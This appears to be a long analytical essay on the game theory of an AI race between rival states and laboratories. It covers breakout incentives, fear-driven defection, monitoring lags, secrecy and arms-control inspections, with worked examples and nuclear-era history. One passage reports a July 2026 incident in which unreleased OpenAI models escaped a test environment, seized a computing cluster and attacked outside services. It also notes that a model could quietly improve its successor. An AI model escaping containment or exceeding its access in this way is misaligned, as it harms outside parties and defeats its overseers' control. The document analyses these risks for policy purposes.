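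In the first row, both states race if a catastrophe would be less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, and both pause if it would be more than 8.9 times as bad. Between those values, each does what it expects the other to do. A government that equates catastrophe with the end of its country might well put the ratio above 1.6, but it would have to put it above 8.9 to pause while its rival raced.

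The uncertainty in the last row is about whether superintelligence is possible and what it would take to build it. More uncertainty makes extra speed less useful, so both thresholds fall. If states become surer of how to build superintelligence as a breakthrough approaches, the thresholds should rise, and disaster would have to look much worse to keep states from racing. Roussel and colleagues do not model this change, since their states choose only once, but it is one way an approaching breakthrough could weaken even restraint based on fear of disaster.

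An unequal race creates another problem, because the two states may respond differently to the same danger. Suppose the leader would win nine times in ten if both made the same choice, and keep the first row's other assumptions. If the harm from a catastrophe is between about 1 and 3.7 times the value of the prize, the leader pauses and the laggard races. The leader is likely to win anyway, so it can be cautious, while the laggard's best chance is to cut corners. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "Subversion". It suggests that a leader should not assume its rival is as willing to pause as it is.

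### The harm that rivals leave out

A state that weighs only its own losses will also race more readily than is good for the two states together. In the example based on Tan's model, deployment is worthwhile for the leader if the prize exceeds 220, but the threshold would be 420 if the leader also counted its rival's losses.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compares this neglect of others' losses with the incentive to win the prize. In an illustrative scenario, three racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms every human scientist, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would lengthen this period to 69 months and cut the chance to 4.1 percent.

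Impatience and the neglect of rivals' losses explain only a small part of the laboratories' haste in this scenario. At racing speed, one more month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard by 0.083. Together, the two motives could justify forgoing a reduction of only 0.0075, so the contest for first place must explain the rest. This split partly reflects Gan's decision to set the strength of the contest so that the laboratories would choose the assumed racing speed. The split also depends on the danger. The contest explains 65 percent of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule in the original scenario, but 44 percent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent.

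Rivals can race despite a danger they all recognise if the prize is large enough. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds a critical market size above which firms race to AGI even though achieving it has a negative expected value for them. If an approaching breakthrough makes the prize look larger but the danger no worse, the shared danger will restrain rivals less.

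### When rivals disagree about the danger

Restraint is harder to maintain if the two sides see different risks, because the agreement then depends on the less worried government. Suppose both governments put a breakout's chance of success at 12 percent, with the payoffs from the start of this section. One thinks a breakout has a 20 percent chance of ruining both sides. Its limit is 14.8 percent, so it complies. The other puts the chance of ruin at 5 percent, which gives a limit of 10.3 percent, so it breaks out. If the first government expects this, it has reason to race too, because holding back would no longer prevent the danger.

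Disagreements this large are plausible. Roussel and colleagues cite survey data in which 38 to 51 percent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe such as permanent loss of control, so about half saw a smaller chance. They believe concern is growing, and point to open letters, opinion polls and the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023. But most of this evidence comes from experts and the American public. The leaders who would decide on a breakout may be less convinced, as the dismissive reactions in both capitals suggest.

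Rivals can also agree that AI is dangerous but disagree about who would handle it better. Suppose a state in Tan's model thinks its own AI would be safe with probability 0.5 and its rival's with probability 0.4. With *D* at 200, being first reduces its expected loss by 0.1 × 200 = 20, twice the cost of deploying, so it would rather lead than follow even if the AI had no other value to it. Its incentive to be first grows with how bad it thinks a disaster would be.

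The same disagreement could determine how rivals react to a serious but survivable AI accident. Tan predicts that such an accident would not slow the race by itself, and could speed it up if each side thought it was the more careful one. In the models of Abraham and colleagues and of Roussel and colleagues, greater expected harm from a disaster can turn a race into an assurance game. An accident would help more if both governments concluded that neither could control the technology than if each blamed the other's carelessness.

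## Why might a state that prefers restraint break it out of fear?

An agreement that both sides want to keep can still break down if one government races only because it expects its rival to. Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks this defensive defection would make arms control around superintelligence very unstable. In a 2024 passage quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, he argued that breakout would be "too easy" because each side would be tempted to race ahead and would fear that others were too.

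### How much suspicion can an agreement bear?

In the earlier example, continued restraint was worth 100, racing after a failed breakout 60, and winning 500. Now count losing to a rival's successful breakout as 0. Let *q* be the chance that a breakout succeeds. If both sides attempt one, suppose the total chance of success stays at *q* and either side is equally likely to win. A state's average payoffs are then:

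| | Rival complies | Rival attempts a breakout |
|---|---|---|
| **State complies** | 100 | 60 − 60*q* |
| **State attempts a breakout** | 60 + 440*q* | 60 + 190*q* |

If *q* is 5 percent, the state gets 100 by complying with a rival that complies and 82 by breaking out. If the rival breaks out, the state gets 57 by complying and 69.5 by breaking out too. So it wants to do whatever its rival does. Let *p* be the chance, as the state sees it, that the rival will attempt a breakout. Complying is at least as good when

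*p* ≤ (40 − 440*q*) / (40 − 190*q*).

The last column below shows the same limit if losing counts as −500, as bad as winning is good.

| Chance that a breakout succeeds (*q*) | Highest tolerable chance of a rival breakout | The same, if losing counts as −500 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 86% | 76% |
| 5% | 59% | 42% |
| 8% | 19% | 11% |
| 9% | 2% | 1% |

At 8 percent, both governments would still do better by keeping the agreement than by breaking it alone, but either would race if it saw a one-in-five chance that the other would break it. As the breakthrough approaches, less suspicion is enough to make a state race, because it gains less by complying if its rival also complies and loses more if its rival does not.

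Each government also has to consider what the other thinks of it. Suppose States A and B both want restraint, and A is certain that B does, but A suspects that B puts the chance of a breakout by A at 20 percent. If *q* is 8 percent, A should expect B to race, so A should race too.

### The fear of being attacked first

The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) analysed this kind of fear in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, a Cold War essay first published in 1958. He imagines an armed householder who meets an armed burglar at night. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to shoot in self-defence.

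Schelling asked whether fear could lead rational players to attack each other even though both prefer peace. In his example, each side gets 1 if neither attacks and 0 if both attack at once. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 0.5 and the other side gets −0.5. Each side also has a known chance of attacking by mistake or without good reason. If that chance is more than 50 percent for one side, the other should strike first.

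Under these assumptions, the two sides' fears do not feed on each other, although he expected them to. If the chance of an irrational attack is 20 percent on each side, both can work out that neither has reason to strike, and the danger stays at 20 percent. If the chance is 80 percent for one side and 20 percent for the other, the calmer side attacks in self-defence, and the other side foresees this and attacks too. Fear of attack has no effect until it crosses a threshold, above which war is certain.

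Fear can build gradually when it makes each side easier to provoke. When a householder confronts a burglar, each one's nervousness makes the other more nervous. Military warning systems can create a similar spiral. A more sensitive system misses fewer real attacks but raises more false alarms. A side that feels threatened will accept more false alarms, which makes it more dangerous to its opponent. The opponent may then make its own system more sensitive.

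An AI agreement would face this problem too, and a false alarm would do more damage late than early. Suppose a government thinks there is a 5 percent chance that its rival has started a breakout, and then detects a sudden rise in power use at a data centre. Such a rise would accompany 90 percent of breakouts but would also occur 10 percent of the time without one, so the government should raise its estimate to 32 percent. If *q* is 5 percent, this estimate is well below the limit of 59 percent and the agreement survives. If *q* is 8 percent, the limit is 19 percent and the government races, although about two in three such alarms are false.

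Schelling concluded that a side can gain by visibly weakening its own ability to launch a surprise attack, or by paying to improve its opponent's warning system. He compared the two sides to distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, because otherwise they cannot do business.

### How a few hostile governments can make everyone arm

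In Schelling's basic model, both sides know how likely the other is to attack without good reason. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) study two governments that know only their own willingness to arm. Each decides whether to build a new weapon without seeing the other's choice. If neither builds, both get 0. Each government has its own cost of building, *c*, which the other does not know. A government that builds alone gains μ from its superiority, and one that does not build while its rival does loses *d*, which is larger than any possible *c*.

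A government whose cost is below μ builds whatever its rival does. Every other government would prefer that nobody built, but will build if it is worried enough. If it puts the chance that its rival will build at *p*, it builds when

*c* ≤ (1 − *p*)μ + *pd*.

Suppose *d* is 10, μ is 0.4 and costs are spread evenly between 0 and 8. Only 5 percent of possible governments are hostile enough to build regardless. But a 5 percent chance of facing one makes building worthwhile at any cost up to 0.88, so 11 percent build. That higher chance raises the cost others will accept, so 18 percent build. The share keeps rising, to 27, 37, 50, 65, 82 and then 100 percent, so both governments build even though each is 95 percent sure that its rival is not hostile.

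Baliga and Sjöström prove that arming spreads to everyone, however rare hostile governments are, if, for every level *c*, the share of governments with costs below *c* is at least *c*/*d*. They call this the multiplier condition. It holds when there are enough governments at intermediate levels of hostility for fear to spread from the most hostile to the most peaceful. If the other 95 percent had costs between 4 and 8, a 5 percent risk would not lead any of them to arm, and the process would stop immediately. Universal arming would still be stable, but it would no longer be the only possible outcome.

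An approaching AI breakthrough could create the conditions for this kind of contagion. In the breakout example, a government that puts its chance of success above 9.1 percent will break out regardless of what its rival does. Suppose each government knows only its own estimate, and there is about a 5 percent chance that its rival's estimate is above that limit. If the possible estimates are spread evenly between 0 and 9.6 percent, fear raises the chance that each side breaks out from 5 to about 12 percent, where it stops. If they are spread evenly between 7 and 9.2 percent, the chance rises from 5 to 17, then to 48, then to 100 percent. Governments that would break out regardless are no more common in the second case, but the others are closer to the limit.

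Fear spreads between two governments in this way only if each is unsure how reluctant the other is to race. Baliga and Sjöström show that if everyone knew one government's cost of racing, that cost was high enough, and hostile types were rare, that government could safely hold back, and so could any rival that was not hostile. A government that could prove its reluctance to race might therefore calm both.

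### Why talking might help

Baliga and Sjöström find that talk can reassure rival governments, even though nothing binds either side to its words and each has a reason to sound peaceful, since it wants the other to hold back. Governments with the lowest and the highest costs of arming both send a friendly message, while those with costs slightly above the lowest send a hostile one. If both messages are hostile, neither side builds. If only one is hostile, both build. If both are friendly, governments with the highest costs hold back and those with the lowest build.

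A moderately tough government that sounds hostile accepts a higher risk of an arms race, but it then knows exactly what its rival will do. Friendly messages also become more informative, because the moderately tough governments that would have spread the fear no longer send them. When truly hostile governments are rare enough, the chance of an arms race falls from 100% to almost zero. But a peaceful government sometimes trusts one that is lying. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of the 1935 naval treaty with Britain, which Hitler signed without intending to respect it.

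They also warn that talk loses its value if striking first brings a large advantage, since a state may then want to strike even a rival it trusts. In a later model from *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019), aggression encourages aggression when conflict does little damage and moving first brings a large advantage. Otherwise, a state that expects its rival to be aggressive has more reason to back down. War between nuclear powers would be extremely destructive, so if an AI breakout risked war, the model implies that fear of the rival would make a state back down, however large the advantage of moving first.

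### When a promise about the future is worthless

A state may also fear what its rival will do after growing stronger. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives two main reasons why rational states fight even though both sides could avoid the costs of war by agreeing on its likely result. States have private information about their strength and resolve, which they have an incentive to misrepresent, and they may be unable to commit to a deal that both would prefer to war.

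A shift in power can create this second problem. Suppose two states divide something worth 10 a year for ten years. A war would leave each side 10 worse off and give the winner everything. State A now has a 50 percent chance of winning, so war is worth 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 to it. A lasting even split would give each side 50. But next year a new weapon will cut A's chance of winning to 10 percent. From then on, war would be worth less than nothing to A, and B would have no reason to keep giving it half. The most B can offer is all of this year's 10, which is less than 40, so A fights now.

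Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that the shift must be large and rapid to have this effect. If A's chance of winning fell only to 45 percent, war next year would still be worth 30.5 to A, so B would have to give A at least that much, which together with this year's 10 would be just enough to keep the peace. B could also keep the peace if A's chance fell from 50 to 10 percent evenly over the nine remaining years, by compensating A for each small loss as it happened. Powell finds the same basic mechanism in pre-emptive attacks and in disputes over territory that would make its owner stronger.

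A decisive AI breakthrough could cause a large and rapid shift in power. The side about to gain power might sincerely want to promise not to exploit its rival. But Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains that both sides know this promise would be worthless once the rising state was dominant. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's two reasons to superintelligence and concludes that there is a significant risk of a pre-emptive war before any state builds it. A breakout could let the weaker side avoid domination without a war, so a frightened government may try it first.

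Mutual restraint avoids the problem as long as it keeps the balance of power steady. The problem returns if one side believes the other is close to a breakthrough despite the agreement, or expects to be behind when the agreement ends. A promise of later payments would not reassure the fearful side, so it would need something now that its rival could not take back.

### The fear of a German atomic bomb

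The American atomic bomb project began largely out of fear. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter, written with the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that a new type of bomb might be possible. The letter also said that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. Many of the scientists who joined the project had fled Europe and believed that Hitler might get the bomb first.

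Germany had a uranium project, but in 1942 its leaders decided against an industrial effort to build a bomb. The Allies did not know about this decision. In late 1944, an American intelligence mission called Alsos found the papers of German physicists in Strasbourg. Its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded from them that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon.

The Manhattan Project continued at full speed. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left around the end of 1944 because he no longer saw a reason for the work, but almost all his colleagues stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States tested its first bomb in July. By then the government had other reasons to finish the bomb, including the war against Japan and future relations with the Soviet Union.

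The United States was at war and had no agreement with Germany to break, so the case cannot show whether better intelligence would have preserved one. But it does show that a project started out of fear may continue after the fear is gone. In the breakout example's terms, *q* had risen so far by 1944 that the United States wanted the bomb whatever Germany was doing. Intelligence might have had more effect in 1942, when success was less certain and much of the money was still unspent.

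### Trust and the speed of detection

Better monitoring should make defensive defection less likely, but a modest improvement can have the opposite effect. Fudenberg and Koh show this in *Racing to Ruin*, their model of two firms that can each stop developing a dangerous technology for good. Each firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay, the monitoring lag. Each also fears that its rival may be an irrational type that will never stop. Trust is the probability that the rival is rational, and it has three zones:

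- With low trust, both firms always race, and disaster is certain to come eventually.
- With medium trust, two rational firms may both stop immediately or both race for ever, depending on what they expect of each other.
- With high trust, it pays to stop first if the rival is too likely to hold out. Two rational firms can still end up racing for ever, but this becomes less likely as trust grows.

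If two firms are supposed to stop at the same moment, each is tempted to continue until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. Faster detection makes waiting more tempting because the wait is shorter and less dangerous. If both firms wait, neither stops. But if one firm is supposed to stop first and the other to follow, faster detection helps, because the first firm spends less time falling behind.

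Their formulas and illustrative values give the thresholds below, where one unit of time is long enough for a race to have a 63 percent chance of causing disaster.

| Average monitoring lag | Trust below which both always race | Trust above which stopping first can pay | What happens if trust is 8.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 8.0% | 20.6% | Both stop or both race |
| 1.0 | 11.1% | 11.1% | Both race |
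| 0.5 | 7.9% | 7.9% | Stopping first can pay |

Cutting the lag from 2.5 to 1 therefore rules out a joint stop, while cutting it further to 0.5 makes restraint possible again, with one firm leading. This restraint is fragile. When the odds that the rival is rational are just above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh can show only that the chance of two rational firms racing for ever is at most about 90 percent. At three times the threshold odds, that maximum falls to 11 percent.

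The trust required is low in this example because stopping together is worth 8.5 times as much as racing. Even instant detection cannot help if trust is below about 5 percent, because a rival that will never stop is just as dangerous when fully visible. For an AI agreement, the result suggests that speeding up inspections, if they remain slow, could undermine a pause that both sides are meant to begin on the same day. It would then help to agree in advance which side stops first and how quickly the other must follow.

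### Can reassurance solve the problem?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the case for racing to superintelligence defeats itself. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. But if the first assumption is true, rivals have reason to attack the project before it succeeds. An AI that powerful could also overwhelm the state that built it if the state lost control of it. Even if the state kept control, the few people in charge of the AI could overthrow its democracy. Katzke and Futerman conclude that both sides should prefer restraint, that the race is therefore an assurance game, or "trust dilemma", and that the main task is to convince each side that the other will comply.

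They add that verification need not be perfect. The worse a race would be compared with restraint, the less confidence a state needs in its rival. In the breakout example, suppose any breakout attempt, by one side or both, has a 20 percent chance of ruining both, and count ruin as 0. At *q* = 8 percent, the tolerable chance of a rival breakout rises from 19 to 60 percent, so the agreement could survive even if inspectors missed a great deal.

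But the danger only delays the problem. With the same 20 percent chance of ruin, the tolerable suspicion falls to 29 percent when *q* reaches 12 percent. When *q* reaches 15 percent, a state would break out even if it fully trusted its rival. The assurance game has then become a prisoner's dilemma, which reassurance cannot solve.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* finds a similar boundary in a game where each side either builds superintelligence or pauses. If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race is a prisoner's dilemma when the chance of losing control is below 10 percent and an assurance game when it is above. How bad it would be to lose the race to a rival does not change this boundary, but it does affect how sure a side must be that its rival will pause. If losing the race is as bad as winning is good, the game's payoffs imply that when the chance of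 losing control is 15 percent, a side should pause only if it is at least 63 percent sure its rival will too. When the chance is 20 percent, it needs to be at least 44 percent sure.

Katzke and Futerman suggest that two governments could trust each other once each had shown it was rational, because neither would then have a reason to defect. Baliga and Sjöström's model is a serious objection, since its governments are all rational but still arm because of a small doubt about each other's preferences. To be trusted, a government would have to show that it saw little to gain from a breakout, which is much harder to prove than rationality.

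Katzke and Futerman describe how fear could overcome a preference for restraint. In their example, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. An agreement could change that decision by lowering the perceived chance that China will build superintelligence to below 10 percent. It would have to do so while the United States still saw a 10 percent risk in building, because if the United States came to see its own AI as safe, it would need much stronger assurances about China.

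## Does secrecy grow as a breakthrough nears, and how much of it can restraint survive?

A government can reassure its rival only about things the rival can check. Data centres are hard to hide, but outsiders can learn how capable an unreleased model is only from its developer or from spies. If laboratories become more secretive as a breakthrough nears, cheating becomes easier just as each side grows more afraid that the other will cheat.

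### Reasons to hide progress and reasons to reveal it

The most obvious reason for secrecy is to protect a lead, since copying a method takes much less time than discovering it. In a 2026 report on automated AI research, the American think tank IFP expects foreign intelligence services to value a laboratory's findings and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) more as AI takes over the research. A thief could then use the stolen model to do AI research as well as for its ordinary uses.

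Secrecy can also prevent an attack. *Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing game whose players act as governments and AI companies racing to build transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. Players stole model weights or algorithms in most games, and they often deceived each other even after agreeing to slow down. When a race split the players into national blocs, the losing side often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. A player who expects such an attack has good reason to hide its progress until its system is ready. The paper relies on the recollections of three people who ran the games, partly to raise awareness of AI risks, so it is weak evidence of what real governments would do.

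A company may also keep quiet to avoid regulation. IFP thinks that visible harm from automated research could lead to badly designed laws, and it mentions a recent proposal to ban AI data centres. An agreement can create the same incentive. Wagman proposes limits that apply once certain warning signs appear, so a side that reports a sign triggers restrictions on itself.

On the other hand, a capability nobody knows about cannot deter anyone. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) assumes that a state reveals a new weapon as soon as it has one, because the weapon strengthens its bargaining position. AI companies also have to show progress to attract investors and customers. And a side that wants restraint may reveal its work to prove it is complying.

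A government probably gains more from secrecy than from disclosure until its project succeeds. If it admits it is close, it gives its rivals a reason to steal, sabotage or race, and it has nothing yet to deter them with. A company that needs money to finish its work, by contrast, gains most from publicity when success looks near. Secrecy is therefore more likely to rise if governments take control of the leading projects.

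### When physicists stopped publishing

In 1935, Leo Szilard proposed that physicists share dangerous nuclear results only with laboratories in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, leading British physicists thought his idea for a nuclear chain reaction was unworkable and found scientific secrecy alien.

The discovery of uranium fission at the end of 1938 made the question urgent. A chain reaction was possible if each split atom released enough neutrons to split others. Groups at Columbia University in New York and under Frédéric Joliot in Paris were measuring how many neutrons were released. Szilard persuaded his Columbia colleagues to delay their papers, and at the end of March 1939 he and his friends cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who had discovered what first, but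 the journals would not print them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately.

Two leading British physicists supported the plan, and a competing group in Washington promised to cooperate. Joliot's group in France refused. They believed in open science, doubted that everyone would comply, and feared that losing credit for their discoveries would cost them funding for nuclear power. The plan also failed partly because the French thought the secret was already out, after an American press release wrongly suggested that the Washington group had published the French team's main result.

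Szilard had wanted Columbia to hold back even if Joliot published. Joliot would eventually have to join in withholding results, because Columbia would know his findings while he did not know theirs. Szilard's colleagues were not convinced, and they published too. In April the French reported that each fission released three to four neutrons. Weart credits the French results with prompting official research programmes in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

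Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission after war broke out in September 1939. American physicists followed in June 1940, after two researchers at Berkeley unwittingly published a step towards making plutonium. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin asked journals to send him papers on fission before printing them, and within weeks his committee controlled which of these papers appeared in the United States. He planned to publish the withheld papers later with their original dates, so their authors would get credit. The secrecy outlasted the war. APS News (2024) describes a 1946 statement asking for the release of withheld research, in which the army agreed that it could now disclose much of the work.

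Secrecy did help the Allies. The Columbia group had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a nuclear reactor, and Szilard and a senior colleague got the group to withhold the result. German scientists wrongly concluded from their own experiments that carbon would not work. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never got enough of it.

But the silence also led the Soviets to suspect that the West was building a bomb. In 1940 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov helped discover that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron, and no Americans responded. Igor Golovin, a colleague of the Soviet programme's leader, later said in a passage quoted by JF Ptak Science Books that this helped convince the Soviets that America was developing a bomb. In 1942 Flerov, by then an army lieutenant, noticed that articles on nuclear physics had disappeared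 from foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were working on a weapon and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*.

Spies probably influenced the Soviet government more than Flerov's letter did. Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb Geographies* attributes the Kremlin's new interest to intelligence reports about large British and American projects, received soon after the German invasion of June 1941. Stalin began a small programme in late 1942 or early 1943, which the Digital Archive credits to both his scientists and the intelligence reports. The silence alerted Flerov because he knew what the journals should have contained, but the intelligence reports gave the government firmer grounds to act.

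### Are AI companies becoming more secretive?

A laboratory's silence is most alarming when silence is unusual. Suppose a government sees a 5 percent chance that a rival has started a breakout. If laboratories in a breakout stop publishing 80 percent of the time, and other laboratories do so 15 percent of the time, silence should raise that estimate to 22 percent. That is above the 19 percent threshold for racing in the earlier example with an 8 percent chance of success. If other laboratories instead stop publishing 60 percent of the time, the estimate rises only to about 7 percent. Routine secrecy therefore causes less alarm, but it also makes a real breakout harder to notice.

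AI companies have moved towards routine secrecy. IFP notes that in 2020 OpenAI published the design, training method and data of GPT-3 in detail, and in 2022 Google published how a model's performance depends on computing power and data. Companies now reveal very little of this kind. For example, outsiders know little about how companies scale up reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, although this has driven much recent progress.

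Models became far more capable over the same years, but also far more profitable. A company that sells access to a model has reason to hide its methods even if no breakthrough is near, so the decline in publishing does not show which motive matters more. IFP believes that the leading companies in both the United States and China already know most of the general technical facts being kept from the public. If so, hiding those facts does little to protect a national lead.

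Restricted releases look more like secrecy that rises with capability. Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from general release because of its hacking ability, and IFP mentions that the US government restricted its deployment too. But Anthropic was limiting who could use the model, not who knew about it, and outsiders still learned a great deal. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that the model could complete tasks that would take a person more than 16 hours. METR has too few test tasks of that length to give a precise figure, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. Even a laboratory willing to prove how capable its model is may therefore have no test that can do so.

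Outsiders know less about the models that companies use internally and have not released. In May 2026 METR published the *Frontier Risk Report*, a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents working inside AI companies. Fudenberg and Koh cite it for the gap between companies' internal and public capabilities. IFP warns that automated research could widen this gap. California and New York require companies to publish safety frameworks that cover internal models, but not to reveal how much research those models do.

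In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models escaped from a test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services. IFP notes that neither state's law would have required OpenAI to disclose this. The attacks left traces at other companies, but a model that quietly improved its successor would not.

Companies volunteer some information. Anthropic has published results on how well its models handle the open-ended tasks its technical staff work on. Its benchmarks suggest that AI progress sped up with the Mythos models, but Epoch AI's independent tests showed no acceleration as of August. A foreign government that wanted to know whether automated research had begun to speed up progress would have to decide which result to trust.

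So far, companies have hidden their methods but advertised what their models can do, which fits commercial caution better than secrecy that rises with capability. This is weak evidence of how they, or their governments, would behave close to a decisive breakthrough. Even IFP, which wants much more openness, makes an exception for major breakthroughs that foreign companies do not yet know about.

### How long a delay can restraint survive?

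Fudenberg and Koh extend their pacing model, in which AI becomes dangerous once it gets ahead of safety research, to calculate how much secrecy there can be before restraint breaks down. In the extension, a firm's new AI model stays hidden for a fixed monitoring lag *L*, until the firm deploys it. Only deployed models earn profits or create danger.

Suppose one firm secretly races at speed 1 while its rival keeps to the speed of safety research, *g*. If the rival takes time *L* to notice, the defector builds a lead of *L*(1 − *g*). The rival then races too, but it cannot close the gap because neither firm can go faster than 1.

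As before, let α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, with a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard above the safety threshold. Pacing is then worth 0.4 per unit of initial profit. If the hazard is 0.9, Fudenberg and Koh's formula for the value of secret racing becomes

0.417 − 0.072e^(−2.4*L*).

With no lag, cheating is worth 0.345, so both firms prefer to pace. A longer lag raises its value towards 0.417. The two options are equal at a lag of about 0.61, which Fudenberg and Koh call *L*\*. With a longer lag, pacing fails. Their formula gives these limits for other hazards:

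| Hazard | Longest lag that pacing survives (*L*\*) | Hidden lead at that lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| 1.0 | no limit | no limit |

In the pacing model, monitoring determines whether pacing survives only when the hazard is between 0.5 and 1. Within that range, the largest gain from defecting that pacing can survive varies widely. At a hazard of 0.9, pacing survives even if a defector could raise its profit 84 percent above the pacing level before the rival responds. At 0.6, it survives only if that gain is below about 9 percent.

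The model's time units have no fixed length. If one unit is a year, the limit is about seven months at a hazard of 0.9 and about one month at 0.6. If every rate in the model were ten times higher, these limits would shrink to about three weeks and about three days, respectively. Inspectors who are fast enough today might therefore be too slow once AI does most of the research.

The longest lag that pacing can survive also shrinks as a firm's own progress becomes more valuable. At a hazard of 0.9, raising that value by a tenth, from α = 2 to 2.2, cuts the limit from 0.61 to 0.36. At α = 2.8, pacing cannot survive any lag. So if a breakthrough makes progress more valuable without making it more dangerous, the two sides will need faster monitoring to keep the restraint they already have.

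Real limits could be longer or shorter. Hidden AI models are harmless in this version, but the OpenAI incident suggests that they can be dangerous before release, which should make secret racing less attractive. On the other hand, the version leaves out the possibility that a firm secretly gains a lead large enough to win outright, which its rival could not punish by racing later. Racing by both firms is also stable at every lag, so fast monitoring makes restraint possible but does not ensure it.

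In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model a race in which stopping is permanent. They find that slow monitoring can keep the race going even if each firm knows the other is rational. If a stop takes too long to detect, neither firm expects the other to follow in time, so neither stops. Faster monitoring rules this out.

### When inspections reveal too much

Inspectors inside a laboratory could shorten the lag, but they might also learn things that help their own government. Coe and Vaynman argue that this tradeoff is the main reason arms control is rare. Inspections must be thorough enough to catch cheating without giving the inspecting state an advantage it would want to exploit. Sometimes no level of inspection can do both, and the two sides arm even though a deal would have been better for each.

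In their model, one state may arm in secret and the other tries to detect it. Let *q* be the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ the chance that monitoring catches an effort that has not yet succeeded. The effort costs *k*, success improves the state's position by *W*, and the deal saves the two sides a total of *S* by avoiding conflict. The state can be persuaded to comply if

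δ[*q* + τ(1 − *q*)]*S* ≥ δ*qW* − *k*.

The left side is the largest reward the other state can offer for compliance, multiplied by the chance that cheating is revealed, either by monitors or by its own success. The right side is the temptation to cheat.

A second condition is that each side must gain at least as much from keeping the deal as from abandoning it, which limits what inspectors can safely learn. The inspecting state could use its inspectors' findings to attack, and the inspected state could expel the inspectors and arm openly.

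For example, suppose the two states share something worth 20 a period, or 200 in total with δ = 0.9. A conflict now would be worth 130 to the inspecting state and 50 to the other, so avoiding it saves 20. Once armed, the inspected state would be in a position worth 150. Arming costs 1 a period. The two conditions then give:

| Chance that secret arming succeeds each period | Detection chance needed if inspections reveal nothing else | Largest advantage inspections may give the inspecting state |
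|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38% | 11.1 |
| 15% | 64% | 6.1 |
| 20% | 93% | 1.1 |

As a technology becomes more likely to succeed, inspectors under an agreement have to catch more cheating while learning less that is useful to their own side. The same would happen as an AI breakthrough approached.

Coe and Vaynman also conclude that if inspections revealed nothing except cheating, a deal would be possible however great the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the other side would respond to cheating as quickly as it would have responded to arming without a deal, so the cheater would gain no military advantage from signing. This suggests that temptation destroys restraint only when cheating can be hidden. But they assume that a state can make only modest progress before its rival responds. If a laboratory could complete the last step in a few days, that assumption would fail, and the rival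 might respond too late even with perfect monitoring.

Iraq is a clear example of how inspections can threaten the inspected state. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it continued to obstruct inspectors. To confirm that the programmes had ended, inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that had hidden the weapons work, which also protected him from assassination. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. American officials took Iraq's resistance as a sign that it was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. A laboratory that refuses inspection for commercial reasons could cause the same misunderstanding.

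The United States and the Soviet Union found a way to verify compliance while limiting what inspectors could learn when they negotiated a ban on intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s. Washington first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own factories. It later proposed access to a single production site, with a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. Both governments came to see the risk as small and signed the treaty.

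AI would be harder to inspect than missiles. Coe and Vaynman expect cyberweapons to be harder to limit than warships, which are large and look nothing like civilian ships. AI software lacks these features too. It helps that private companies run the leading American laboratories, because inspections are less risky at civilian sites with few military secrets. But inspectors who understand a laboratory's research well enough to confirm that it is not close to a breakthrough may also learn how to achieve one. IFP thinks a reliable international agreement today would probably require large-scale inspections or shutting down data centres. The side in the lead would have the most to lose from such inspections, and would have the strongest reasons to refuse them when its rival most needed them.

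## Did arms agreements fail when a new weapon was within reach?

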